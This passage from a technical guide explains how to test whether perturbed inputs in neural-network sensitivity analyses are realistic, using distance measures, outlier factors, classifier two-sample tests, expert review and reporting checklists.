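If the two sets have the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a result chance alone would produce, the tester shuffles the labels "real" and "perturbed" many times and recalculates it. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) used this measure and found that LIME's perturbed inputs differed significantly from the training data. The paper suggests sampling real training cases near the one under study instead. The measure gives a single number for the whole set, so it doesn't identify which records are implausible.

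### Distance to real cases

The Mahalanobis distance works for individual records, but it assumes that the data form a single cloud that is densest in the middle. The average record always has a distance of zero, even if it could never occur. In the Lorenz system, for example, the average state would count as the most ordinary.

With many features, a very small distance from the mean is also suspicious. If a table has 1,000 independent standard normal features, nearly all real records lie at a distance of 29 to 34 from the mean. A record with every feature set to its mean lies at distance zero, where the density is highest, but no real record comes close to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a region can have a high density and still contain few typical cases. The tester should therefore flag unusually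 small distances as well as unusually large ones.

Measuring the distance from a perturbed record to the nearest real records avoids assuming that the data form a single cluster. The tester should leave out the record that the perturbed one came from, because a record with one altered column nearly always lies close to its original. The features also need comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance.

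A fixed cutoff for this distance would be too strict where real cases are sparse, such as among very old patients, and too lenient where they are crowded. The local outlier factor corrects for this:

1. Find the k real records nearest to the perturbed one.
2. Estimate the density around the perturbed record as 1 divided by its average distance to them. (The full method raises very short distances to a minimum, so that near-duplicates don't distort the result.)
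3. Estimate the density around each of the k neighbours in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the perturbed record's density.

A factor near 1 means the record is about as crowded as its neighbours. If it lies 3 units from them while they lie 1 unit from their own neighbours, the factor is about 3. To choose a cutoff, the tester can calculate the factor for real records that the network didn't see in training and pick a value that few of them exceed. *DCFO* (2025) shows how to find the smallest change that would make an outlier ordinary, which could help a tester see which feature makes the record an outlier.

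*FCx* (2026) adds the local outlier factor to a method for counterfactual explanations, because a case can satisfy all the constraints and still lie far from other cases. As the paper describes it, the calculation compares generated cases with one another. A tight cluster of impossible records would pass this test, so generated cases should be compared with real records instead.

Another density-based criterion uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a case into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures plausibility by the squared difference between a case and its rebuilt version, since a network trained on real cases should rebuild unrealistic ones badly. But an autoencoder that compresses too little can rebuild almost any case well, even an unrealistic one, and one that compresses too much will rebuild unusual real cases badly.

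A more accurate density model isn't necessarily better at detecting implausible inputs. Li and colleagues fitted several density models to an image classifier's internal features and found that the models that described the training images more accurately were worse at detecting images from other sources. A density shows how common an input is among the training data, but whether the input came from another source also depends on how common it is in that source. Densities also depend on the scale used for each feature, so replacing a feature with its logarithm can change which of two inputs looks more likely.

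### Training a classifier to find the perturbed inputs

Distances depend on the tester's choice of scale and neighbours. A classifier can instead learn for itself what distinguishes perturbed inputs from real ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label the real cases 0 and an equal number of perturbed cases 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
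3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be if the two kinds of case had the same distribution.

If the real and perturbed cases have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The real and perturbed cases should come from different original records. The classifier must receive the unchanged features as well as the replaced ones, because values drawn from a conditional distribution have to fit the unchanged features.

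Many researchers report the AUC instead of accuracy. Here the AUC is the probability that the classifier finds a random perturbed case more suspicious than a random real one. It has a serious blind spot. Suppose 2% of the perturbed cases are obviously impossible and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones. The classifier always ranks the impossible cases correctly and guesses at the others:

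AUC = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

With 1,000 real and 1,000 perturbed inputs, the AUC varies by about 0.013 by chance, so 0.51 looks like a pass. But a few impossible inputs can still dominate a sensitivity test. If 2% of the perturbed inputs are impossible and each changes the network's output by 0.9, while each of the others changes it by 0.01, the average change is 0.028, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the impossible inputs.

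The classifier's results for individual cases are more useful. If C is its estimate of the probability that a case is real, the case's weight is

w = C / (1 − C)

With equal numbers of real and perturbed cases, this estimates how many times as common such a case is in the real data as in the perturbed data. In the example, a perfect classifier would give the impossible cases a weight of 0 and all the others about 1.02. Plotting the weights would reveal the impossible cases, and the tester could then inspect each one.

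Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, demonstrated this with simulated particle jets. They removed every jet above a certain mass from one set and trained classifiers to distinguish the altered set from the complete one, using 100,000 jets of each kind. The AUC stayed close to 0.5, but the heavy jets missing from the altered set produced a long tail of high weights. Perturbed data more often have the opposite fault, extra cases that shouldn't exist, so the tester should start with the lowest weights.

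An AUC near 0.5 may also mean that the classifier is too weak. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.95 and the tester shuffles one of them. A logistic regression that uses only the two raw values can do no better than guess, because shuffling doesn't change either feature's average. A classifier that can use the product of the features would detect many of the shuffled records. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

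The tester can check the classifier by planting faults, such as 2% of records with contradictory values, and seeing whether those records get low weights. Diefenbacher and colleagues also suggest counting each perturbed case in proportion to its weight, then checking whether the histograms match the real ones. If they don't, the classifier is unreliable, although a match doesn't prove it has learned every combination. Results can also vary between training runs, so Das and colleagues averaged 25 versions of their classifier.

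The test can also wrongly reject suitable data. *GalaxyFlow* (2022) warns that physically irrelevant clues can give an AUC of 1 even when the generated data are perfectly suitable. For example, if real glucose readings are whole numbers and perturbed ones have three decimal places, a classifier will separate them at once. Rounding the perturbed readings removes this clue. The classifier's most important features usually show where such clues are.

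Perturbed inputs can pass the classifier test and still be off-distribution. Flek and colleagues designed top-quark events to meet four requirements for plausibility, and the events passed the test even though their joint distribution had changed. The tester should therefore record which rules each case broke, its distance to real cases and its weight, and then calculate the sensitivity with and without the suspicious cases. If the two results differ much, the one that includes the suspicious cases depended on inputs that may never occur.

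### Expert review and the network's outputs

Experts can recognise mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. They should review the perturbed cases with the worst scores and a random sample of the rest, mixed with real cases, without being told which are real. The real cases show how often an expert wrongly rejects a case. If an expert finds no fault in 50 random perturbed cases, up to about 6% of all the perturbed cases could still be implausible. Whenever an expert rejects a case, the tester should ask why and, if possible, turn the reason into a rule.

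Automatic scores are a poor substitute for this review. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for plausibility and four other qualities. Across all 85, the average distance to the five nearest training cases had almost no correlation with the overall rating (absolute value below 0.1). Only one of seven automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with it (0.31). It is unclear whether higher values of that score went with better or worse ratings, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale.

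The participants weren't experts, and they agreed little with one another. They also rated whether an explanation was satisfying and detailed enough, which has little to do with whether a record could exist. These limitations are a reason to use several reviewers who know the subject and to ask them only whether the case is possible.

The last check is to compare the network's outputs on perturbed inputs with its outputs on real ones. A predicted house price of minus one million dollars, as in the Boston example, clearly shows that the network is extrapolating. If the output is a probability, it always lies between 0 and 1, so the tester should look at the raw score that the network converts into that probability.

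An absurd output is a reason to re-examine the input, but not to discard it automatically. Discarding every case with a large change in output would remove the effect that the test is meant to measure. A sensible output also does not show that the input was realistic, since the climate network gave a reasonable temperature even for a frozen planet.

### Realistic data and familiar data

Except for inspecting outputs, these checks test whether an input resembles the data. A tester can also check whether the network represents the input much as it represents training cases, by measuring the distance to the nearest training cases in the network's internal representation, as Picard and colleagues did with partly filled images. The two kinds of check can give different results, because a network learns only the distinctions its task requires.

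Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its internal representation separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way.

The network's confidence also doesn't show whether an input is familiar. In tests of 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues set confidence cutoffs that accepted 95% of ordinary images. On average, the same cutoffs accepted more than 60% of images from outside the training classes. The networks were also often unsure about ordinary photographs that contained several objects, even though these came from the same source as the training data.

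The best use of an input depends on both properties:

| | Familiar to the network | Unfamiliar to the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | Use it to predict normal behaviour | Keep it, since the network may receive such a case, but expect a less reliable output |
| **Unrealistic** | Use it to find out what the network computes, but not to predict normal behaviour | Discard it, unless it simulates a fault |

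The boiler network that ignores its second sensor illustrates the lower left case. Contradictory readings are unrealistic, but they look familiar to a network that uses only one of them. A rare disease illustrates the upper right case. Removing patients who have it because their data are unfamiliar to the network would hide the cases where the network is most likely to fail.

Distances inside the network are also noisy, because most of the numbers in the internal representation are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of those numbers, detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful combinations were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, and a tester wouldn't know them in advance.

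Comparing several networks trained from different random seeds can help identify unrealistic inputs, since the networks' outputs often differ when they extrapolate. But similar outputs don't prove that an input is realistic. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a method that also relies on uncertainty about the model's parameters became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the amount of ordinary training data grew. The additional data reduced that uncertainty without providing any information about the unfamiliar images.

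### What to report

Plausibility results mean little without the size of the perturbation, because an unchanged input passes every check. Picard and colleagues found a related trade-off for images: ordinary fillers that removed more information also produced images that were more unusual for the network. The report should therefore let readers judge both the plausibility of the perturbed inputs and the size of the perturbation.

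In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The next table compares it with what a sensitivity test should report, using an imaginary test of the diabetes network:

| What to report | Example | In Sarpong and Commey's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | How much do predictions depend on knowing a patient's age? | Partly: the model, the output and the case, but not the purpose |
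| The replacement rule | Ages from the 20 most similar patients | Yes |
| The size of the perturbation | Age changed by 6 years on average | Partly: the distribution of the perturbations |
| Plausibility results | 3% of perturbed records flagged, against 1% of real ones; the result without them | No |
| A second replacement rule | Ages from a fitted statistical model; the same three features ranked highest | No |
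| Several training seeds | The range of results for five networks | No |

The random seeds in the checklist are the ones used to sample replacements. Varying them shows whether the tester drew enough replacements. Checking whether the result depends on randomness in training, which was Hase and colleagues' concern, requires retraining the network with different seeds. A tester who can't do this should say so in the report and limit the conclusions to that one network.

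The two replacement rules should be designed to measure the same thing. Marginal and conditional draws can legitimately give different results, so a difference between them wouldn't show that either result is unreliable. Two approximations of the same conditional draw should give similar results, and a large difference means that at least one approximation is poor.

Some of Sarpong and Commey's other items belong in any report. They ask researchers to state whether the output is a probability or a raw score, and how they grouped the inputs into features. They also ask researchers to replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the sensitivity scores change substantially. If they don't, the scores don't describe what the network learned.

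In their closest item to a plausibility check, they ask researchers to name the known failures that might apply. In one worked example, on a credit model, they note that income has a 0.71 correlation with the debt-to-income ratio. The ratio is calculated from income, so replacing income alone leaves the old ratio in place and implies a different debt. Naming the correlation warns readers of this possible problem, but they would need a count of the records with contradictory figures to see how large it is.
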